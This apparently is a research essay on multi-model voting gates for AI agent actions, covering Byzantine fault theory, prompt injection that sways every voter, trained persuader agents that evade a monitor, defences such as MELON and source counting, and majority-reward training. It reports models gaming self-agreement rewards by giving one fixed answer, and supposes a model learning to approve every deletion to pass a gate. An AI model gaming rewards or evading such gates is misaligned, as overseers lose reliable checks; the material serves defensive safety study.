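| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |

Under the four-of-five gate, one corrupted voter makes a wrongful deletion about eight times as likely, up from 0.046%, although at least three honest voters must also approve it by mistake. Unanimity gives every voter a veto, which may be acceptable for deletions because they can wait. It would be a poor choice for a gate that decides whether to shut down an overheating machine, because blocking the shutdown causes the harm.

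The counting rule can also be a weakness. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) report an attack on their own protocol, in which agents judge whether evidence supports a claim. Eight honest agents had split five to three for "insufficient". Two Byzantine agents then voted "support", which tied the vote, and the published tie-break rule favoured "support". The protocol therefore certified the honest minority's view. This violated none of its theorems, because none covered this case. Xu and colleagues fixed the problem with four lines of code that require a winning margin of at least one vote. A gate whose threshold is more than half of the voters can't have this problem, because two opposing answers can't both reach it.

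### Tests with language-model agents

Some groups of agents have no trusted vote counter, so they must settle on an answer by exchanging messages. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it sent the others a proposed number and a reason. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents then had the same number and one of them had started with it.

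Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Telling the agents that Byzantine agents might be present, when none were, lowered the success rate of the better model from 75.4% to 59.1%. The models were small (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), so frontier models may do better.

Most failures were liveness failures, in which the agents ran out of time. They rarely stopped on an invalid result, even when up to four Byzantine agents joined eight honest ones. For a gate that refuses by default, running out of time amounts to forced abstention, which wastes work but deletes nothing. But the experiment is weak evidence that Byzantine agents can't steer a group to a harmful choice, because they were told to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number. They also had to send everyone the same message, so the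 experiment didn't include the conflicting messages that make the generals' problem hard.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* reports that a simple filter nearly eliminated such failures among 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model. Before an agent saw the others' numbers, a program removed the highest and lowest few, as many from each end as there were Byzantine agents. The agents then agreed in almost every run, even when more than a third of the group was Byzantine. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the worst possible adversary. The Byzantine agents in this test were instructed to push towards the extremes, which are the values the filter removes. An adversary that stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it.

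Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that a group of seven agents could tolerate six malicious ones. The "malicious" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini. They used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones didn't. Their method picks the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break ties, so one confident agent can outweigh six unsure ones. In the best version, a classifier estimated each model's confidence from its internal activity, and the group got all ten questions right in both mathematics and safety. When the models stated their own confidence instead, a fully connected group got nine of the mathematics questions right but only three of the safety questions. The test shows that confidence can help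 identify the stronger model, but none of the six weaker agents was trying to deceive anyone.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method against an agent that always claimed a confidence of 1.0 for wrong answers. One such agent among seven reduced the accuracy of the group's majority answer to 0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

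In their own method, each agent ignores the other agents' claimed confidence and scores their answers itself. It discards the lowest-scoring answers that score below its own, up to a fixed number, then revises its answer using the rest. After six rounds on AIME 2025, the majority was right 77–83% of the time, depending on which agents could communicate. On another mathematics competition, with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries, the majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 10% under Zheng and colleagues' method.

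Three of the seven agents were adversaries, which is well above a third. But the four honest agents had all solved every problem before they exchanged any messages, so a trusted program that counted the seven first answers would have found four correct ones each time and scored 100%. Discussion made the honest agents worse, even with the filter. That is a good reason to have voters answer separately whenever a program can count the votes.

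### How a group can tolerate more than a third

The generals' problem is hard because a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from the commander and the other lieutenants, any of whom may lie. By contrast, an agent given a mathematics problem can work out the answer itself.

Augustine and colleagues study a clear version of this difference in *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (2025). Their parties want to learn the contents of a data source that all of them can read and none can alter. An honest party can learn the truth even if every other party lies, by reading everything itself. This solution is trivial, but it requires each party to make a large number of queries. To save queries, the parties can share the reading and compare reports. When reports conflict, an honest party looks up only the points on which they differ. With such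 methods, the parties can tolerate any share of faulty members below 100%.

A voter in the database example could similarly check the billing system to see whether the customer had closed the account. This protects that voter's answer but not the gate's decision. If four corrupted voters approve the deletion, a four-of-five gate passes it, whatever the fifth voter found. To benefit from the fifth voter's check, the gate would have to escalate on a single well-supported objection or read the billing record itself. If all five voters are corrupted, they may all agree, and a method that looks up only disputed points would then check nothing.

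Lee and colleagues' agents are in a weaker position than Augustine and colleagues' parties because the agents' source of truth is their own judgement. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. Self-checking is therefore most useful for things that are easy to check, such as a sum or a database record, and least useful when voters have to judge whether an action is harmful.

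### How far the theory carries over

Classical voting assumes that all healthy computers produce the same output from the same input. Language models don't, so a gate's designer has to decide whether a mistake by an uncompromised model counts as a fault. If it does, the number of faults can easily exceed the limit, which for nine voters is two under the 3f + 1 bound, or four with a trusted counter. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 cases, with no adversary involved.

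*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) raises the further objection that the standard theory assumes a fixed, known number of faulty agents, whereas a compromise can spread from one agent to another. Its conclusion that the classical guarantees are "inapplicable" to networks of language-model agents is too strong, because some of Augustine and colleagues' protocols work even if the adversary picks a new set of faulty parties in every round, provided that their share never exceeds the limit. The theory guarantees nothing beyond that limit, however, and a spreading compromise may well exceed it.

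The limit on f, the number of faulty voters, is hardest to justify when the voters are copies of one model. Protocols usually assume that it holds. Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), for example, requires most of the agents that write answers and most of those that score them to be honest. If a server failure corrupts one copy out of four, f is 1 and the theory applies. But a fault from the model's training is in every copy, so f would be 4 with four copies and 100 with a hundred. Signatures don't help either, because each copy would sign its harmful vote with a valid key.

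deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that 3f + 1 AI modules should vote on important actions. They warn that identical copies could all fail in the same way, and recommend different designs, training data and suppliers. But one of their examples shows how much still depends on the majority being right. Four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one as a person, so the car drives on. In their story the lone module is mistaken. If the other four shared an error, as the A320's two frozen sensors did, the same vote would send the car into a person.

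For a mixed panel, counting the votes each model controls is safer than counting voters. Suppose a five-of-seven gate gives four votes to copies of one model and one vote to each of three other models. A fault in the first model corrupts four votes, which is enough to block every action, since blocking takes three, but not enough to force one, which takes five. Limiting each model to two votes would prevent any single model from doing either, as long as the models don't fail together.

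*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that tries to enforce that last condition. It admits a voter to the panel only if its failures are not too correlated with those of any voter already chosen, and the permitted correlation is lower for riskier actions. The gate can recompute which voters belong on the panel, so an attacker can't substitute a more favorable voter undetected. Certain voters can also veto an action by rejecting it with high confidence. This protects against a mistaken majority, but a corrupted voter with veto power could easily block actions. The correlation limit applies to pairs of voters, and as Chen showed, pairwise figures don't determine how often a whole panel fails.

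## Can one injected text sway every voter?

The guarantees of Byzantine agreement theory hold only while few enough voters are faulty. An attacker can get around that limit by writing text that all the voters will read, without tampering with any of them.

This is called prompt injection, and it happens when the voters follow the text as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its user's request and outside material, such as a web page or an email, as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. The attacker doesn't need access to the model itself.

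In the database example, all five voters read the customer's support ticket. Text injected there is a common cause of error, like the water in the A320's sensors. Adding voters doesn't remove it, because they would read the same ticket.

An attacker chooses which tickets carry the injected text, so the share π in Chen's formula can be as high as the attacker likes, and tests on ordinary tickets can't be used to estimate it.

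### What voting does to an injection

Many injections work only some of the time, and voting can filter out the unreliable ones. The table shows a four-of-five gate, assuming that all five voters would be right without the injected text and that the text sways each one independently.

| Chance that the text sways a given voter | Text favouring a wrongful deletion gets it through | Text against a rightful deletion blocks it |
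|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 19% | 81% |
| 80% | 74% | 99% |

An injected text that sways a voter one time in ten almost never gets a wrongful deletion through the gate, but the gate does little to stop a text that works eight times in ten. Blocking a deletion is easier at every success rate because it takes only two votes.

Assuming that a text sways each voter independently makes the gate look more secure. If half of all injected texts sway every voter and the rest sway none, the gate passes 50% of the texts, compared with 19% under independence.

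### Does an injection that works on one model work on others?

A panel of different models helps if a text that sways one of them doesn't sway the others. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested this with six models that carried out tasks on copies of popular websites. They used 630 combinations of a task and an injected text, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked on the attacker's link or button. The success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

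Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The injections that worked on the most robust model were roughly a subset of those that worked on the weaker ones.

The overlap is much larger than chance would produce. GPT-5 followed 80 of the 630 injections and Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed 128. If their failures were independent, they would have followed about 16 of the same injections, but they shared 72. Their error correlation is 0.66, higher than for any pair in Kohli's panel of judges. Part of this correlation arises because one way of presenting the link worked far better than the other on every model, which is not very reassuring because an attacker would choose the better one.

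Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found the same asymmetry in a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, had a 0% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5.

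Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so these success rates are higher than a typical attacker would achieve. They could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate the overlap. Still, one group of 63 nearly identical texts worked across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) later reported that an attacking model trained against one frontier model could also beat others, including GPT-6-Luna.

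If susceptibility is roughly nested like this, an attacker who wants to get a harmful action through a unanimity gate has to sway the most robust voter, and a text that does so will probably sway the rest. Adding weak voters therefore gives little extra protection. It also makes forced abstention easier, because the attacker can block an action by swaying only the weakest voter. With a lower threshold, the attacker may not need to sway the most robust voter at all. In a three-of-five gate with one robust model and four weak ones, for example, swaying three of the weak ones is enough to get a harmful action through.

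These results mostly concern pairs of models, and pairwise results don't determine how often a whole panel fails. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) measured panels directly, using AI judges that grade other models' answers. An attack counted as successful if it shifted a score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

| Judge or committee | Attack success |
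|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Three different models | 39.4% |
| Five different models | 26.8% |
| Seven different models | 19.3% |

Maloyan compares the committees with Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge. A committee of three was not clearly better than Claude 3 Opus alone, since each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. A committee of seven was clearly better than either judge alone. In preliminary experiments, committees from a single model family helped much less. The models are now old, and an attacker who tuned the text against the whole committee might succeed more than 19.3% of the time.

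Defences tested only on fixed attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was an ordinary program that checked the model's output.

### When voters read each other's arguments

If voters discuss a case before the final vote, an injected text can spread through their arguments. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with five agents running on GPT-4o and an orchestrator, another model that reads their conclusions and acts. The user had authorised only a change of address, but injected text in a shared file sent the agents to an unrelated bill containing a request for payment.

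At first, two of the five agents recommended paying. After one round of discussion, all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent given the same file read the bill but paid nothing. A gate requiring four of five votes would have stopped the payment only if it had counted the votes from before the discussion.

That is a single case, but in tasks of this kind, discussion made attacks through shared files more effective on 11 of 12 measures. On factual questions, discussion usually helped the agents resist attacks. When Liu and colleagues planted false documents, discussion cut the rate of wrong answers to 74% of a single agent's.

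A dishonest participant can do more damage than a planted file because it can respond to objections. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one such insider in a group with three honest agents, which answered multiple-choice questions over three rounds. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, and the insider ran on a smaller model that Ju and colleagues had trained to persuade, using a simulation of the honest agents. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. These figures exclude the insider's own answers, so the whole drop came from persuasion.

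A monitoring model that read the transcripts identified the insider in only 13.0% of debates, and it falsely accused an agent in 20.5% of debates without one. Three filters from research on Byzantine faults, including those of Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, raised debate accuracy only to between 32% and 46%. Training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without the attack restored it to 68.8%. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against the retrained agents, so an attacker who adapts might still succeed.

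Liu and colleagues' agents were much harder to persuade. Across the set-ups they tested, at most 3.26% of honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The insider's training probably explains much of the difference. When Ju and colleagues used an untrained insider that did not plan its messages, accuracy fell only to 61.0%. Their honest agents were also small models. None of these studies tested a trained persuader on agents as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

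Liu and colleagues also had three of the five agents collude on a wrong answer, enough to win any majority vote. The orchestrator adopted a wrong answer on only 28.3% of the questions the group had answered correctly without an attack. With GPT-6 Astra in every role, it did so on two of 61 questions (3.28%). A model that weighs the evidence can therefore outperform a vote count when most voters are corrupted. But the orchestrator is also a single point of failure. When Liu and colleagues corrupted its instructions, the attack succeeded every time.

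The most useful comparison for a gate is between discussion and separate votes by equally misinformed voters. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three agents in a group a false passage relevant to the question. None of the agents was trying to deceive the others. With one agent misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than a majority vote of separate answers, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. With two or three misinformed, discussion was often better, by up to 24 points.

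That second result supports discussion, because an injected text in a shared ticket reaches every voter. But Becker and colleagues' passages contained false claims rather than instructions, and no agent had been trained to defend them.

Accuracy can fall as a debate goes on, even without injected text. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that this could happen even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Conformity may be one reason. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that majority pressure suppresses agents' independent corrections.

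### Texts that only have to cause disagreement

An attacker who wants to stop an action has an easier job. The text doesn't have to make voters agree on anything in particular.

Ju and colleagues' second experiment shows that disruption can take little skill. Three honest agents started at random points on a line and had ten rounds to gather at one of those points. They succeeded in 45.8% of games on their own, 30.4% when a fourth participant announced random positions, and 14.0% with a trained insider. These agents had to negotiate, which voters in a gate don't, so the numbers don't carry over directly.

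Better training can't remove this route entirely, because a careful voter should refuse to delete the database if a ticket contains signs that someone is impersonating the customer. An attacker can plant such signs in a genuine request, and the voter will be right to refuse given the evidence it has.

### Giving each voter different documents

A gate can avoid showing the same text to every voter. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies this idea to systems that look up documents before they answer. Its method divides the documents into groups that don't overlap, has the model answer separately from each group, and combines the answers. A poisoned document can affect only the answer from its own group.

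If each voter reads a different document, we can prove how many poisoned documents a vote can withstand. Suppose ten voters split 7 to 3. Changing one document changes at most one vote, so the closest possible result is 6 to 4, and the majority stands. Changing two can produce a 5 to 5 tie. In general, changing f votes reduces the winner's lead by at most 2f, so the result is safe if the lead is greater than 2f. The proof doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is or whether its author knows about the defence.

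A gate with a higher threshold needs a different calculation. If an action requires seven votes out of ten and gets exactly seven, one poisoned document is enough to block it. If the threshold is k votes, an approval survives f poisoned documents when the action has at least k + f votes, and a refusal survives them when the action has fewer than k − f.

The method needs several documents that can each support an answer. Ten web pages may all state who won a prize, but a customer usually files one ticket. Splitting that ticket among voters would leave each with a fragment. A company could instead give one voter the ticket, another the billing record and a third the login history. Each would then judge the deletion on partial evidence, so honest voters would disagree more often.

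The proof also holds only if the number of poisoned documents is limited, so a single attacker who can publish six of the ten web pages can control the majority.

### When agreement is a warning

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement in the opposite way. It runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the same outside material but a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If both runs produce the same action, it raises an alarm.

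Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains text that makes the agent send a file to a stranger. The normal run sends the file. The masked run also sends it, even though it contains no user request, so the instruction must have come from the email. Without an injection, nothing in the masked run would prompt an action, so the two runs would differ.

The normal run may do the user's task first and follow the injected text later, so the defence stores every action from the masked run and checks each new action in the normal run against the whole list. An action in the masked run alone doesn't raise an alarm, because many injections fail once the agent has a real task, and stopping the agent each time would block harmless work.

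A version of MELON that also added a protective prompt cut attack success on GPT-4o to 0.32% on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injected text. The agent still completed 68.7% of its tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers have since got past MELON.

Injected text can also force MELON to abstain. *MINE* (2026) tested the defence on questions about documents that contained injected text. MELON stopped the attacks only by discarding the document, and accuracy fell to 9.8%, or 0.86% on longer documents. *MINE* proposes a rival defence, although its attack targeted that defence and not MELON. The test also measured answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues designed MELON to check actions.

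Support tickets pose a harder problem because they are supposed to contain requests. If a company tells its agent to handle incoming tickets and a customer legitimately asks for a deletion, the masked run may propose that deletion too. The comparison shows that the instruction came from the ticket, but not whether the ticket's author had the right to give it.

### Counting sources instead of votes

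A gate can let voters share material without counting the same evidence twice. In *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a rule for robots that hand objects to people. When several models interpret the same camera image, their agreement is only weak evidence that the image wasn't misleading.

Their rule groups outputs that come from the same source, keeps only the weakest support for each action within each group, and then adds up the groups. Suppose two readings of one image support a handover with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and a reading from another camera supports it with 0.7. Adding all three gives 2.1, but the rule gives 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and more readings of the first image can't raise that total. A separate check counts the groups that support an action and requires a person to confirm it if there are too few.

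Jin and colleagues tested the check on 2,400 constructed cases in which three outputs confidently agreed on a wrong action. One output came from a spoken command. The other two described the scene's geometry and the risk along the robot's path, but they shared a source, so the check counted only two sources. It required three, so it sent every case to a person. With the check off, all 2,400 wrong actions passed.

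These cases show that the rule does what its designers intended. They don't show how often shared sources cause false agreement in practice, because Jin and colleagues built every case to trigger the check. They also don't show that the rule can distinguish correct actions from wrong ones. The simulated robot had only two sources, so it could never reach three, and the rule would also have sent equally confident agreement on a correct action to a person. On the benchmark's other 28,800 cases, turning the check off made no difference to the main measure of risk.

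Results were less striking in a test on recorded robot tasks. Copying each model output up to eight times changed none of the 720 decisions, as intended. With the larger of two models, counting by camera approved 47 correct actions and counting every output approved 48. Neither method approved a wrong action, so counting by camera had no errors to prevent.

The rule also depends on records of where each output came from. Jin and colleagues deliberately introduced mistakes into the grouping of outputs by source. When half the grouping was wrong, wrong actions got through in 4.92% of all cases if the mistakes treated shared sources as separate, and in 1.06% if they merged separate sources. The rate was 8.75% when sources were ignored altogether.

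Counted this way, five voters who read the same support ticket have one source. The billing record and the login history could add two more if the ticket's author can't alter them. Two tickets from different accounts are harder to classify because one person may have written both. Since wrongly separating sources did more harm than wrongly merging them, a gate for deletions should count such tickets as one source until someone has checked who wrote them.

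## Does rewarding agreement teach a model to agree with itself?

Injected text affects votes only on inputs that contain it, but training that rewards agreement can make a model's samples agree on every case, even without an attacker.

Researchers already reward models for agreeing with themselves, for reasons unrelated to safety gates. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on matching a known correct answer, which somebody has to supply. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the model's own votes instead. The model answers each problem 32 times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The algorithm then updates the model and moves on to new problems, so each vote comes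 from the latest version. A similar method, test-time reinforcement learning, does the same with the questions on which the model will be tested.

### One question, five samples

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.4. In a group of five samples, the wrong answer wins the vote if it appears three, four or five times. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

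The update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. After a 3–2 vote for the wrong answer, the average reward is 0.6. Each wrong answer's reward is 0.4 above that average and each right answer's is 0.6 below it, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely. If all five samples agree, every reward equals the average and nothing changes.

| Probability of the wrong answer | The majority of five is wrong | The update favours the wrong answer | The update favours the right answer | All five agree, so no update |
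|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 40% | 1% | 59% |

The right answer wins nearly a third of the votes at first, but each vote it loses makes it less likely to win later ones. Once most votes are unanimous, training on this question almost stops, leaving the model with the wrong answer.

### Why the leading answer tends towards certainty

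With a very large group of samples, the most likely answer wins every vote. Each update makes that answer more likely, so its probability approaches 1. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that in smaller groups, where other answers sometimes win, the most likely answer still gains on every other answer on average. Both results hold whether or not the most likely answer is correct.

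The argument assumes that the question is trained alone, the probability of each answer can move separately, and no other reward or penalty pulls the other way. None of these assumptions fully holds in real training. For example, developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which could keep the probability below 1. Shafayat and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind, but it didn't prevent the collapse described below.

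*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the conclusion to other rewards that a model generates from its own outputs, such as rewards for confidence. It finds that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps where those preferences were right and hurts where they were wrong.

### When a wrong majority locks in

If two answers start close together, a few lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead for good. Hwang and colleagues derived the probability of this. Let ζ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities, and η the size of each update. For small updates, the runner-up wins with probability

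P(Y > ζ / (s√η))

where Y is a standard normal variable and s measures the noise in the votes. In the example above, ζ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and s works out at about 0.54. With η = 0.1, a typical value in their experiments, the right answer has about a 1% chance of ending up on top, even though it wins 32% of individual votes at the start. Smaller updates lower that chance further, because each lucky vote counts for less.

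In a real model the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers one answer's probability also moves the others. The simple formula ignores this coupling, and Hwang and colleagues found that it predicted actual training badly. To make it fit, they had to assume updates 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones. They then measured the coupling before training and used it to simulate the votes. These predictions were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards.

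The experiments used three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 500 ten-option questions for each. A question counted as decided once an answer reached 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 updates, that answer was never overtaken on any of the 1,792 decided questions. But the early leader won only 83% of the time when each question was trained alone and 68% when 64 questions were trained together. The law covers single-letter answers, without long reasoning or a penalty for drift, so it may not describe how an agent's proposed actions become fixed.

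### Agreement can rise while accuracy collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems. Accuracy on separate tests rose for the first 400 to 600 updates, at first about as fast as in training with true labels, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward for agreement suddenly jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words followed by the number 1.

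Giving the same answer to every problem is an optimal strategy when the reward is for matching the majority, because every sample then matches and earns the maximum reward. Solving the problems is much harder and could not earn more.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could game a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a model doing this on science problems. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for matching the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy improved at first but collapsed after about 500 updates, and by update 846 it was answering 0 to every problem.

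The two responses they print are stranger than Shafayat and colleagues' gibberish. In a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly reasons that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In another about the top speed of a wheel, its reasoning reaches the right formula. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer, and both earned the full reward. In these two cases, at least, the model could still solve the problem, but training had taught it to give a final answer that didn't follow from its reasoning. A gate that compared only final answers would have measured perfect agreement.

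Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked the majority's share of the votes while training Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The share rose much faster with majority rewards than with true labels. With majority rewards, accuracy stopped improving once the share neared its ceiling, at around update 125. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with majority rewards and to 62.7% with true labels, but the 62.7% is inflated because that model trained on the answers to its test.

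### What average accuracy hides

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems that the models could initially solve at least sometimes. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved.

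The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, fared worst. Its accuracy fell on 53.8% of one benchmark's problems, even though its average accuracy on that benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Both can happen because training pushes the model's accuracy towards 0% on a problem it solves 40% of the time and towards 100% on one it solves 60% of the time.

That change does little harm to average accuracy but can make a gate useless. Suppose a model faces two questions, each with only one possible wrong answer, and gets the first right 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. If training moves the first to 100% and the second to 0%, average accuracy stays at 50%. Before training, a five-of-five gate would have stopped 91% of the model's answers and passed a wrong one 4.4% of the time. After training, the model's answers to each question never disagree, so the gate stops nothing and passes a wrong answer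 half the time.

Which answer led early doesn't explain all of Lin and colleagues' losses. On the problems that Llama ultimately got wrong, the right answer had won about 58% of the early votes. Lin and colleagues selected these problems by their final outcome, which would favour cases where chance led the model to the wrong answer, but training on other questions probably contributed too. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows that questions sharing parameters can collapse together.

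The harm was much smaller in stronger models. Qwen3-4B was already reliably right on 74.4% of the problems in the same benchmark, and its accuracy fell on only 0.8%. We would expect this if majority rewards mainly entrench the answers a model already tends to give. The result is only partly reassuring for a gate, because designers want the gate for the cases that even a good model gets wrong.

### Why majority rewards often help

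Despite these failures, the method can work well. Shafayat and colleagues' model matched one trained with true labels on two of their three training sets, and its accuracy roughly doubled at the peak on all three. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report that majority rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on a standard mathematics benchmark from 32.7% to 73.0%. Using a program to check the calculations, and giving checked answers more votes, raised the score to 74.6%. The gain from checking was larger on harder problems, where the majority is more often wrong.

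Results differ a lot between models and set-ups. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models specialised in mathematics improved, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse even as its reward rose. Liao and colleagues improved the same Llama model from 43.9% to 61.6%, but they trained it on the test questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained on separate ones.

Majority rewards can help even on questions where the majority is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the way training combines what the model learns from many problems into one update of shared parameters. In a batch of typical size, a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote matters only if many wrong votes push in the same direction. In mathematics they mostly don't, because a wrong answer to one problem has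 little to do with a wrong answer to the next. Their effects cancel out, while the effects of right answers add up because sound methods carry over between problems.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by comparing the update from majority votes with the update from true labels. After correcting for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. Reversing 20% of the true rewards at random didn't change the direction. But when they reversed 20% systematically, penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the resulting update and the true one fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). When they reversed 31% this way, the cosine was negative, so training would have made the model worse.

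They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority rewards and tested it on 134 hard problems outside its training set. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. A wrong majority is therefore not always permanent, at least on questions the model isn't being trained on.

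This doesn't contradict the evidence of lock-in and collapse. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same questions, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up in that case. The collapse Shafayat and colleagues saw came after hundreds of updates, while Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20. Even within those 20, the model's outputs started to become much more random after update 15.

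Their results also show agreement rising faster than the accuracy of the majority vote. On the full benchmark, training with majority rewards raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training with true labels. It raised the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for true labels. Most of the single-answer gain came from individual samples moving towards answers that the vote would already have picked. This helps someone who wants one good answer, but for a gate it means that the model's remaining mistakes are more likely to come with broad agreement.

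### If passing the gate earns a reward

All these experiments rewarded agreement on exam-style questions, and none rewarded a model for getting an action through a safety gate. Applying their results to gates is therefore an inference.

A company could reward agreement without meaning to. It might train an agent to complete tasks, with a blocked task scoring zero. It might penalize each escalation because people's time is expensive. Or it might fine-tune the model on past actions that the gate approved. In each case, a harmful action that passes the gate can be rewarded as much as a harmless one, unless another part of the reward penalizes the harm.

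If the same model casts all five votes on whether to delete a database, it could earn the maximum reward for passing the gate by approving every deletion. If the reward only penalises split votes, refusing every deletion would score equally well. Refusing them all would be safe but useless, and a reward for completed tasks would push the model towards approval.

The cancellation that Wilson and colleagues describe would probably be weaker here. Wrong answers in mathematics differ from problem to problem, but a wrongful approval is always the same answer, "approve". A reward for passing the gate would push towards that answer in every case, much like a rule shared across problems.

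Training can do damage without teaching the model to approve everything. Suppose the model wrongly approves 10% of the time on easy cases and 60% of the time on a few hard ones. Rewarding its samples for matching the majority would tend to push the first rate towards zero and the second towards 100%. A gate that requires at least four of five samples to approve initially passes the wrongful deletion in 34% of the hard cases. If the model comes to approve those cases 99% of the time, the gate passes it in 99.9% of them. Meanwhile, the company would see fewer escalations and, because most cases are easy, higher average accuracy.

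This can happen without any intention to deceive, unlike when a model makes its samples match on purpose. The update makes rewarded outputs more likely whatever the model's goals are, and Qwen2.5-3B presumably had no plan when it answered 0. Keeping the gate's verdict out of the reward would remove this pressure.

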